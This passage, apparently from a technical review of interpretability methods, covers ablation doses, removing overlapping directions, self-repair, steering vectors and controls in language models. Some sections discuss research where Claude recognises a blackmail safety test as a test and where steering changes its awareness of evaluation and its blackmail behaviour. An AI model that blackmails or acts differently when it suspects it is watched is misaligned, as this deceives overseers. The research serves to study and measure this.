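| Optimised constant | How well can the model do if the coordinate carries no information about the prompt? | It needs training, and the constant depends on the training loss |

The optimised constant is the replacement value that minimises the model's average loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they give at least as high a loss on the prompts used for the optimisation. If their loss is much higher, part of their effect comes from the inserted value rather than the lost information.

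Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt x with a partner x′ that calls for the opposite answer. Suppose a coordinate has the values a(x) and a(x′) on the two prompts, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing it by v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value.

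For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to 4 on both removes the difference. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −4 and changes the activation two and a half times as much as a full swap to 3. On the false statement, setting it to 0 moves it from 3 further away from 5, so the edit strengthens the signal it was supposed to delete.

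The mean is safer but not neutral. If half the reference statements are true, the mean is 4 and the dose is 0. If three quarters are true, the mean is 4.5, which leaves half of the true statement's signal in place. The dose also differs between pairs. On another pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, a mean of 4 gives a dose of −5 because the difference between the two activations is so small. If the replacement value comes from another prompt, the dose depends on that prompt. In all these cases the dose depends on the data, so an experimenter has to calculate it to know how strong the edit was.

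### How to pick the top k

The simplest ranking is by activation, which selects the directions with the largest coordinates or inner products. This shows what is most strongly present, but a large coordinate may matter little to the output. Ranking by estimated effect takes this into account. To first order, setting coordinate cᵢ to zero changes the outcome F by

−cᵢ (∂F/∂cᵢ)

A coordinate of 10 with a gradient of 0.1 has an estimated effect of size 1, while a coordinate of 2 with a gradient of 3 has an estimated effect of size 6. Ranking by magnitude would therefore remove the first coordinate before the second, and ranking by estimated effect would reverse that order. Ranking by effect needs a backward pass and a choice of F. Because it selects coordinates for their influence on F, the experimenter should measure the drop in F on new prompts.

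Ranking by inner product may also select vectors for several near-synonyms, so that removing ten J-lens vectors deletes fewer than ten distinct concepts. Sparse coding avoids much of this redundancy. In their study of Mamba models, Wang and Reid used gradient pursuit, a sparse coding method, to select up to ten J-lens vectors at each token and layer of an unedited run, then removed them in a second run.

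Wang and Reid's results on Mamba-2 also show how a ranking can go wrong. One raw dimension of the residual stream was 128 times as large as the median dimension, and it gave many of the J-lens vectors a shared component. After the J-lens directions were ablated, the model still got 22 of the 37 questions it had previously answered correctly. Removing raw dimensions chosen to match the edit in variance left 22 or 26 right, so ablating the J-lens directions did no more damage than the controls. When they left the dominant dimension's row out of the lens while constructing the directions, the model got only 12 right after the ablation. However, the modified lens was worse at finding known intermediate concepts on three of six task families.

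Selecting the top k coordinates separately at each token suits a question about a whole class of content, such as whether the model needs its most active J-lens vectors for a task. It does not test any particular concept, since the edit may remove "France" at one token and "grammar" at the next. Across a long text, it can remove hundreds of different directions even though k is ten. Fixing the directions in advance tests a narrower hypothesis. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) takes the differences between activations on 32 matched pairs of inputs and finds their main directions. It keeps the fewest that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences, up to 4 for an attention head and 8 for an MLP. It then removes those directions from the component's output weights, so the same ablation applies to every input.

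Results can depend heavily on k. In one experiment on looped transformers, Wang and Reid found no effect when they removed a single direction, but did find one when they removed ten. Removing too few directions can leave related ones that carry the same content, while removing too many can damage the model in general. It is therefore better to report a curve over several values of k, next to a curve for the same numbers of control directions.

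### Removing directions that overlap

"Remove these directions" has one meaning if they are orthogonal and several if they aren't. Take the earlier activation x = (3, 1) with the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8):

| Method | Result | Inner product with a | Inner product with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Remove the span of a and b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both projections at once | (−1.56, −1.08) | −1.56 | −1.80 |
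| Remove a, then b | (−0.48, 0.36) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove b, then a | (0, −1.08) | 0 | −0.86 |

Subtracting both projections at once, as x − 3a − 2.6b, removes too much because each inner product includes some of the other direction's content. The result points roughly opposite to x, so a later component that reads a or b receives a negative signal instead of none.

Removing the directions in turn is less extreme, but the result depends on the order. Removing a gives (0, 1), which still has an inner product of 0.8 with b. Subtracting 0.8b then adds back a negative amount of a. Repeating the two steps would converge to (0, 0).

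The error from subtracting everything at once grows with k. If k unit vectors all have the same cosine ρ with each other, this method multiplies the activation's component along their average direction by

−(k − 1)ρ

In Ouro, the J-lens vectors for two countries have an average cosine of 0.36. For ten vectors with that cosine between each pair, the factor would be −3.24, so the edit would be strong negative steering even if the experimenter called it an ablation.

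Only removing the span brings every inner product to zero. With the directions as the columns of V, the formula is

x′ = x − VV†x

This method also has a drawback, because it deletes everything in the span of the selected directions, including parts of other concepts that overlap with it. In the two-dimensional example, it deletes the whole activation, whatever it represented. Subtracting only the selected terms of a sparse decomposition would leave the other terms intact, but the result might still have nonzero inner products with the selected directions.

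*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its ablation as zeroing the activation's projection onto each of ten J-lens vectors. Taken literally, this requires removing the activation's component in their span, and a formal appendix defines the remainder the same way.

### The J-lens ablation study

Gurnee and colleagues used this ablation to test which abilities of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depend on J-lens directions. They removed the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors from the residual stream at each token position and each layer in a band. They exempted the vectors for the unedited run's ten most likely output tokens, because removing those could have stopped the model from saying an answer it had already worked out.

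The light, medium and heavy ablations differed only in the range of layers they covered. A control removed random directions over the medium range. The unedited model scored close to 100% on the 50 two-step questions from the swap experiments, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The same edits changed far fewer predictions on ordinary text. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. In these cases, the ablated model continued fluently but made a more generic guess.

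The researchers then ran a battery of fourteen tasks:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | MMLU (multiple-choice questions), odd-one-out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), sentiment, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) |
| Score well below that of unedited Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Caesar cipher, analogies, summarization, TriviaQA (trivia questions), two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
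| Much less harm when the model wrote out its working | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with and without written steps |

They conclude that the model needs J-lens directions for flexible reasoning but not for parsing, classifying or extracting text. The selectivity is good evidence against general damage, since a broken model would not keep its scores on five tasks. However, the impaired and unaffected tasks don't perfectly match the divide between reasoning and other abilities. TriviaQA mostly tests recall, and the study elsewhere treats one-step recall as automatic. Most of the unaffected tasks also ask the model to choose or copy an answer, while most of the impaired ones require it to write its own text, which gives errors more chances to accumulate. Written-out mathematics also involves a lot of text but held up fairly well, which counts against this alternative explanation.

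Gurnee and colleagues explain the mathematics result by saying that a model that writes down its intermediate results no longer has to hold them internally. The result fits this explanation, but the exemption rule may also account for some of the gap. When the model is about to write an intermediate number, that number is probably among its ten likeliest outputs, so the ablation leaves it in place. When the model answers directly, the same number never becomes a likely output, so the ablation can remove it. Repeating the test without the exemption, or with a fixed list of exempt tokens, would show how much the exemption contributes.

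The random-direction control covered only the medium range of layers, so the near-zero accuracy under heavy ablation lacks a control on the same layers. A random control also needs to remove about as much of the activation as the ablation it is compared with. Projecting out ten random directions from an activation with 3,584 dimensions removes less than 0.3% of its squared length on average, while projecting out the ten most active J-lens vectors will usually remove more.

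In a follow-up experiment with stricter controls, the researchers asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the top ten J-lens directions from layers 38–54, on a scale where 100 is the last layer. The answers stayed fluent but used much less language about experience. Control edits of the same size at each token left this language near its usual level. Some of these controls also selected the one or ten directions most strongly aligned with the activation, but from other sets, such as SAE features or activations on unrelated text, so they matched the ablation's selection method as well as its size. Increasing k or ablating later layers tended to make the answers incoherent, and on Haiku 4.5 coherence declined before the content changed.

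Ablating ten J-lens vectors also leaves some active ones in place, since roughly 25 are typically active at once. A task the model can still do after the ablation may depend on the remaining vectors, or on content that has no J-lens vector. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects J-lens ablations to remove only a fraction of each concept, because the vectors are approximate. Pushing the activation further in a vector's negative direction could remove more of the concept, but would also amplify the error in the vector.

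The effect of removing a single vector can depend on the layer and the question. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked Claude to name either the country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in response to both questions. Removing it from layers 38–54 hardly affected naming, but when asked for a different country, the model answered "France" about five times as often. Testing only naming would have missed this effect at the earlier layers.

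### Suppressing one sparse autoencoder feature

In the same study, the researchers suppressed a single SAE feature. Its J-lens readout listed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", although the feature was active on passages of technical prose, which might suggest that it represents a scientific style. It was also active in a safety test where the model, working as an email assistant, discovers an executive's affair and could use it for blackmail. The model said that the scenario looked like a test in 28 of 50 responses before the edit and 10 of 50 after it.

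A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers suppressed the feature by steering against it, which may have pushed its coordinate past zero. They also measured what the model says, and Nanda points out that interventions on test awareness may just make the model less likely to produce certain words. The result shows that the feature affects whether the model mentions a test, but doesn't establish that it affects whether the model recognizes one.

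### When later components offset a removal

Later layers can compensate for an ablation, so the output may change little even when the removed component contributed a lot. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. When they removed the attention heads that copy the right name, backup heads began to copy it instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. They also found late MLPs that normally push down the model's top answer.

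Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the phenomenon, which researchers now call self-repair, most systematically. They attributed part of it to normalisation and part to small sets of late neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

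Normalisation can partly offset the effect of removing a component, even if no other component changes its behaviour. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose one head contributes 2 to the logit difference and everything else contributes 3, for a total of 5. If removing the head shrinks the residual stream by 10%, the model divides the remaining 3 by 0.9, which gives 3.33. The measured drop is 1.67 instead of 2. An experimenter can check for this by keeping the divisor at its value from the unedited run.

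### Repair or a constant counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that other components start compensating when one is ablated. A component that always opposes another will appear to compensate when the other is ablated. Suppose c adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later component r always adds −0.5 times whatever c adds. In the unedited model, r contributes −1. Ablating c raises r's contribution to 0, which offsets half the loss of c's 2, but r has followed the same rule throughout.

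Deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on only when c is missing, because it compares just two points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They moved these neurons through a series of doses λ and measured how much later directions contributed at each dose. To measure how much a direction r contributed, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, computed in a run with the corresponding edit to the core, and recorded how much the margin fell.

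For doses between 1 and −1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The term own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight: it opposes the core's signal and supports the right answer more as that signal weakens. If γ_r is positive, r passes the signal on. Of the 81 later directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the edit could reach followed the same rule on the Mary-and-John task, and all seven were counterweights.

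This is strong evidence that constant opposition explains much of what looks like repair on these tasks. The claim that it is the single explanation goes further than the results:

- Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't follow the rule.
- In the larger models, the tests covered one task at one token position, and only directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth or falsity.
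- The line usually stops holding beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off, and zero ablation often lands outside the range where it holds.
- The dose describes a single coordinate, but McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, whose outputs can't all lie on one line.

A small effect means different things under the two accounts. If a backup switches on only after the deletion, the small effect understates what c does in the unedited model. If r instead offsets c on every ordinary run, c's net contribution is small, because c adds 2 and causes r to subtract 1. The ablation then gives the right net effect but doesn't show how much c writes directly.

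Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalisation could explain their results, and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in three prominent counterweights. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because a deletion tends to shrink the residual stream, while moving a neuron towards its opposite value adds a new signal and can enlarge it. They would still hold the divisor fixed in any experiment that deletes a component.

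### How to test for compensation

The most direct way to test whether later components offset an ablation's effect is to repeat the ablation while holding those components at their outputs from the unedited run. If the effect grows, they were offsetting it. For example, late MLPs offset about a fifth of the effect when Gao and Gao edited two attention heads in Qwen3-4B. Holding a component fixed also blocks any part of the effect that normally passes through it, so the experimenter should hold different groups of components fixed, as well as all of them together.

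Removing the signal in steps helps distinguish a backup from a counterweight. A later component is probably a backup if its contribution stays the same until most of the signal is gone and then changes sharply. It is more likely a counterweight if its contribution changes from the start, in proportion to the amount removed. Two or three intermediate steps are enough for a first check, provided they keep the coordinate within its normal range.

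The model can also compensate by rebuilding the removed content. The experimenter can read the coordinate in later layers and, if it returns, hold it at its replacement value in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly held a concept's J-lens coordinates at their unedited values while swapping the rest of its vector. In Ouro, where each loop tends to rebuild the content, Wang and Reid had to ablate in every remaining loop. In Huginn, which repeats a four-layer core sixteen times, ablations had an effect only over about two repetitions, and ablating in the last window of that length was as effective as ablating in every repetition.

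An experimenter who suspects that one component backs up another can test this by removing both. Suppose removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.2, removing B lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 3. Then both components matter, but either can nearly make up for the loss of the other. Removing both is a larger edit than removing one, so the experiment needs a control that removes A together with an unrelated component of B's size.

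In Wang and Reid's work on Mamba-2, the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts better from the model's recurrent state than from its residual stream. Yet when they removed up to ten J-lens directions from the state at every layer in the band, all 37 correct answers stayed correct. The model may not use those directions, or the residual stream may have supplied the same information. Removing the concept from both places at once would help decide between these explanations.

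## Adding a steering vector

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how much of v the experimenter adds, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. The experimenter can keep raising α until the model's output changes, whereas a swap or an ablation is limited by what the activation already contains. Researchers use steering more often to control models than to explain them, and most published comparisons measure control.

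### Where the vector comes from

Most steering vectors come from the learned bases described earlier: probe weights, SAE feature directions, J-lens vectors, and differences between mean activations on contrasting prompts. Researchers can also train v directly by freezing the model's weights and using gradient descent to find the vector that makes a set of example responses most probable. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, calls the result a supervised steering vector. It also introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

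Probe weights and differences of means are calculated without considering how adding the vector changes the output. The J-lens and training on responses both take this effect into account.

### Stating the strength

The value of α means little by itself. Adding a vector of length 10 is a large edit to an activation of length 20 and a small one to an activation of length 200. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, so these components read v in proportion to everything else in the stream. A more informative number is the relative strength,

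r = |αv| / |h|

where |h| is the usual length of an activation at that layer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose, tests values of r from 0.05 to 0.5. If v is at right angles to h, the edit turns the activation by arctan r and multiplies its length by √(1 + r²):

| Relative strength | Change in angle | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
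| 0.05 | 3° | +0.1% |
| 0.5 | 27° | +12% |
| 2 | 63° | +124% |

According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), the change in an activation's angle determines the effect on meaning, while the change in its length strongly influences whether the model can continue coherently. Restoring the original length after steering is not always best, because at high steering strengths a modest increase in length made the text considerably more probable under a language model and barely changed the steering effect.

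A steering vector's relative strength can be misleadingly low when a few dimensions of the activation have extreme values. Suppose one entry of an activation is 100 and the remaining entries form a vector of length 20. A steering vector of length 10 that is zero in the extreme dimension has a relative strength of only about 0.1, but it is half as long as the rest of the activation.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, warn against comparing methods at equal α, because α multiplies different quantities in different methods. They use the normalised distance between the original and edited activations instead. Wu and colleagues multiply a steering factor by the largest activation recorded for the concept. A factor above 1 means the experimenter is adding more of the concept than was recorded in the model, so the factor is worth reporting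 next to r.

### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by trial. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Try strengths 1 to 5 at two candidate layers, with five questions for each combination.
2. Keep the combination that expresses the trait most while its average coherence score is at least 75.
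3. Search around that strength in steps of 0.1 and apply the same rule.

The search stops early if a setting scores at least 90 for the trait and at least 75 for coherence. These scores are rough because each is an average over only five questions. If coherence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15, the average has a standard error of 6.7, so a setting can easily pass or fail by chance. The questions also come from the set used to make the training data, so the final measurement needs new ones.

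The layer at which the vector is added affects what a successful result shows. After the last layer, adding αv changes each token's logit by about αu · v, where u is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. This change doesn't depend on the context, except through the final normalisation. Steering in very late layers is therefore close to adding a fixed bonus to certain tokens' logits. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers that can use the added content.

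The choice of positions to steer matters for a similar reason. Steering every generated token can push a word into the output at each step, but steering only the prompt can't do this directly. Success with prompt-only steering is therefore more informative about how the model uses the content.

### What happens as the strength rises

Steering usually does little at low strengths. As the strength increases, the intended behaviour becomes more common, but beyond some point the text becomes incoherent. *PIVOT* (2026) found this pattern when it steered a tutoring model towards particular teaching moves. The rate of the intended move peaked at moderate strengths and then fell, while relevance and fluency stayed high at first and later dropped sharply.

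*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors, scaled by α, at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and tested the model on a benchmark of harmful requests. At α = 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one met the criterion for misalignment. Only 63 responses were coherent at α = 3, and 4 at α = 5. The misalignment score was low at α = 1 because the edit did too little, and low at α = 5 because hardly any of the text was coherent. Someone who tested only those two values might wrongly conclude that the vectors have no effect. Adding them at 16 layers also makes the total dose much larger than α suggests.

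The usable range of steering strengths depends on the target. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered models towards different types of question, and fluency began to suffer at lower strengths for some types than for others. One possible reason is that the unsteered model rarely asks those types of question, so it needs stronger steering to produce them. The range also depends on the starting text. In the *Typhoon* experiment, steering from calm into storm was easy, but the reverse was harder.

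### Reporting the effect and coherence together

AxBench combines the two in one score. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is 0 if any rating is 0. A response full of the concept that ignores the question therefore scores 0, and so does a good answer that never mentions the concept. But ratings of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both give 1.5, although the first response only partly expresses the concept and the second only partly answers the question. Researchers should report the three ratings separately as well, preferably as curves over the whole range of strengths.

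Another option is to count only results above a quality threshold, but this can change which concepts are in the comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tried this on AxBench. Raising the threshold from 1.4 to 1.5 excluded concepts that steering with principal components handled badly, so that method's measured gain over the unsteered score rose from 96% to 119%. At 1.7, no concept passed for every method.

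A steered model can write fluently and still be wrong more often than it would without steering, so coherence ratings don't replace tests of ability. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered responses with the lowest coherence were 30–35% accurate, and those with the highest were 70–90% accurate. But the correlation across individual responses was only about 0.30, so coherence accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy.

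### How steering compares with prompting

AxBench tests 500 concepts on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method gets 144 training examples per concept. The researchers choose the steering factor on half of ten instructions and score the method on the other half. The prompting baseline simply puts a short text written for the concept before the instruction. Averaged over four combinations of model and layer, the results were:

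| Method | Detecting the concept (chance = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. This is further evidence that a direction that can be used to read a concept may work poorly for changing it. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.7 to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 did not.

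The SAE result is open to dispute. Wu and colleagues attribute it partly to the automatic labels for SAE features, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses steering to check such labels and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The concepts are another limitation because they come from SAE features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that these are often very specific and not organised by domain or level of detail.

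The newest broad comparison is SteerScope, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. It covers 23 methods on the same two models and measures eleven kinds of side effect, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics, social bias and changes in refusals. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. These are some of the changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, on scales from 0 to 2:

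| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR, a method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), steers at all layers and adjusts the steering strength at each token. It beats prompting at expressing the concept and on AxBench's overall score, so steering has improved since 2025. Its side effects averaged 11–12% of each measure's range.

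Training the intervention usually helps in both benchmarks, but their exact rankings are less reliable. Every single-layer method in SteerScope edits layer 20. In AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20, so SteerScope's results may understate how well this method can work. The supervised steering vector scored almost nothing at layer 20 in AxBench but had a clear effect in SteerScope. Scores from different protocols are not comparable either. LoRA scored about 0.64 on the smaller model in AxBench, while *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 on the same model and concepts, with shorter responses and different instructions.

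### Averages hide failures on individual prompts

Early demonstrations of steering often relied on a few examples or on averages. In 2024, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* showed that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, sometimes because of biases unrelated to the concept. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that vectors raised the average logit difference but moved 29–43% of samples in the wrong direction, and that this share depended strongly on the dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports shares between 3% and 50% for individual datasets.

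The 2025 paper also found that steering worked better when the activation differences between the paired training examples pointed in similar directions. This makes sense because the steering vector is the average of those differences. If the differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of c with each other, their mean has an average cosine of about √c with them. When c = 0.04, that is only 0.2, so the mean is a poor match for almost all of them.

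Later methods such as A-PSR adapt the steering strength to the activation, but their effects still depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to four other languages, the outputs of most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly, but relevance suffered more than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency for 9. Experimenters should therefore report the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect, as well as the mean effect.

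### A concept that surfaces when the model is asked

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses steering to test whether a model can report an added concept. The prompt tells Claude that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asks what it detects, if anything. The researchers begin Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, then let Claude name it. Without steering, Claude's most likely answer is "elephant", and the J-lens already shows "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message.

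The researchers then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations on the user's turn. They tested 100 concepts over a range of strengths. In most trials, Claude named the added concept. In the "lightning" example, it said the word only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

This timing is more informative than a general rise in the word's frequency would be. A vector that made the model say "lightning" regardless of context would also produce the word where it didn't fit. Here, the edit was on earlier tokens and the word appeared only where it answered the question, so the content must have reached later positions through attention.

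A uniform increase in the concept's logit could also partly produce this pattern. Suppose the edit raises the logit of "lightning" by 6 throughout the reply. If "lightning" is normally 15 below the top word in the middle of a sentence and 4 below "elephant" at the blank, it becomes the top word only at the blank. The researchers did track the concept's rank at other positions, but they summarised it by the reciprocal of the rank, which barely changes when a word rises from 10,000th to 500th place. Comparing the change in the logit at each position would address this. Another useful test would be to ask for something else at the blank, such as an animal, and see whether "lightning" still appears.

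The study also split each concept's difference-of-means vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When scaled to equal length, it produced reports nearly as often as the pure J-lens vectors did, while the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength. This fits the claim that J-lens directions carry what the model can report. It is also what one would expect if those directions mainly make words more likely, since the J-lens defines them by that effect.

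### The word-promotion objection

A steering vector may only make a word more likely. Once the model samples that word, it becomes part of the input for later tokens, so a small change in one token's probability can change the whole response. For example, a model that writes "this looks like a test" will probably then behave as if it were being tested, whether or not steering changed its assessment of the situation.

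Let W be the event that the word appears and Y the behaviour of interest. Then

P(Y) = P(W) P(Y | W) + P(no W) P(Y | no W)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of responses that don't mention a test and in none that do. If it mentions a test in 60% of responses, it misbehaves in 16% of all responses. If steering lowers the mentions to 20% but leaves the misbehaviour rate within each kind of response unchanged, the overall rate doubles to 32%.

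Success measures that count mentions of the concept can't detect this problem. Bhalla and colleagues found that logit lens directions, which come straight from the output vocabulary, steered text towards simple topics better than SAEs and probes did. They measured whether the topic appeared in the text, which gave directions tied to words an advantage. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) choose features partly by how much they raise the probability of Hindi or Spanish tokens in the first three steps of a response. This criterion suits their aim of changing the output language, but it can't show that a feature does more than favour those tokens.

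In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda raises this objection to the experiments in which suppressing signs of test awareness changed Claude's behaviour in a blackmail scenario. He calls it the "boring hypothesis" and suspects that deleting the relevant words from the output vocabulary would also have reduced talk of being tested. But he still expects some real effect. The unedited model never resorted to blackmail, even in responses that did not mention a test. If the edit only removed the word, the rate of blackmail in such responses, P(Y | no W), should have stayed at zero, so any blackmail after the edit needs another explanation. The strength of this argument depends on how many unedited responses did not mention a test. In the SAE experiment described earlier, 22 of 50 did not, and seeing no blackmail in 22 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

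Several tests address the objection more directly:

- **Score responses without the word.** This is easy to do with existing data, but steering changes which responses lack the word, so the two groups may differ in other ways.
- **Block the word in both runs.** The experimenter sets its probability to zero with and without steering, and does the same for close synonyms. Any remaining difference can't come from the model writing those words.
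- **Block the word without steering.** If this alone reproduces the effect, the result gives no reason to think that steering did more.
- **Keep the text fixed.** The experimenter gives both runs the same partial response and compares the logits for the next decision, so no sampled word can intervene.
- **Measure an answer that isn't the word.** Adding "ant" and getting "6" is stronger evidence than adding "ant" and getting "ant".

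The ablation described earlier is one of the results that already pass a test of this kind. Removing the "France" vector from early layers made Claude say "France" more often when asked for a different country. If the vector only promoted its word, removing it should have made Claude say "France" less often. An equally large push against another country's vector had a smaller effect.

Nanda and colleagues found another example in Qwen3.6-27B. On ambiguous sentences, their J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns, continuing rhymes and responding to requests for wordplay. It normally identified "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but under steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. A lower probability of writing those Chinese tokens doesn't readily explain this change,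 because the model gave its interpretation in English.

This evidence is preliminary. The researchers used two hand-picked prompts per task and, for each prompt and vector, chose the largest strength that still gave coherent text. They then scored only coherent, relevant responses. Steering may have damaged the model in ways that this filter missed.

### What successful steering says about natural use

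Successful steering shows that later layers respond to v in the intended way at the tested strength. Comparing v with a control, such as a random vector of the same length, can establish that v has an effect beyond the control's, but not that the unedited model uses v. Training can find a vector that steers well even if the unedited model doesn't use it, and the strength may lie far outside the range of natural activations.

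The evidence that the model normally uses v is stronger if adding a small, natural amount of v is enough to produce the effect, and if removing the amount already present has the opposite effect. The pun experiment did not meet the second condition. Steering against the Chinese tokens changed the responses, but ablating them had little effect. The ablation may have failed because J-lens vectors capture only part of a concept, as Nanda argues for such vectors in general. Alternatively, strong negative steering may have put the model in a state it doesn't normally reach, in which case the changed responses are weak evidence of how the model usually recognises a pun.

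## Controls for size, direction, place and hidden answers

If swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6", the model may have looked up the number of legs on an ant. But any edit of that size might have changed the answer, or the "ant" vector might already have partly encoded the answer "6". A matched control tests one of these alternative explanations by keeping a property of the edit, such as its size, and removing its supposed content. Each control leaves other explanations open, so an experiment usually needs several.

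### Random directions of equal length

The usual control for size moves the activation equally far in a random direction. The experimenter should match the realised length, the distance the tested edit actually moved the activation at each layer and position, because this distance varies even at a fixed strength. Projection transfer, for example, moves the activation by |h · a||b − a|, so its edits are larger where the source concept is stronger.

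Wang and Reid matched the length of their random directions to the length of the actual edit at each site. In earlier edits to Mamba-3's recurrent state, projection transfer produced the requested answer on 19 of 90 two-step questions, while the matched control did so on 1. In Mamba-1 the counts were 7 and 1, a much less convincing gap.

The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If k out of n random edits do at least as well as the tested edit, a cautious p-value is

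p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

With k = 0, five random directions can't give a p-value below 0.167, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Zhou ran into this limit in the FearCaut-Qwen study of earthquake damage. At double the main strength, the fear direction added 62.2 percentage points to the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged. The largest increase from any of the five random directions was 10.8 points, but the p-value was still 0.167.

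Zhou used a single random direction at the main strength. It raised the share by 5.4 points, compared with 48.6 for the fear direction. The random direction's confidence interval, −5 to 16 points, describes variation between buildings, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between random directions.

A control can also show that one effect is specific to a direction but fail to show this for another effect. Zhou measured discrimination, meaning how well the model separates unsafe buildings from the rest regardless of how readily it flags them. The fear direction lowered discrimination by 0.49, and the random direction lowered it by 0.60. The increase in flagging seems specific to the fear direction, but any change of that size to the activations could have caused the loss of discrimination. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall across the three safety ratings, rose by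 0.17 with the fear direction and 0.06 with the random one. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this gain is not clearly specific to fear either.

### Why isotropic directions are a weak control

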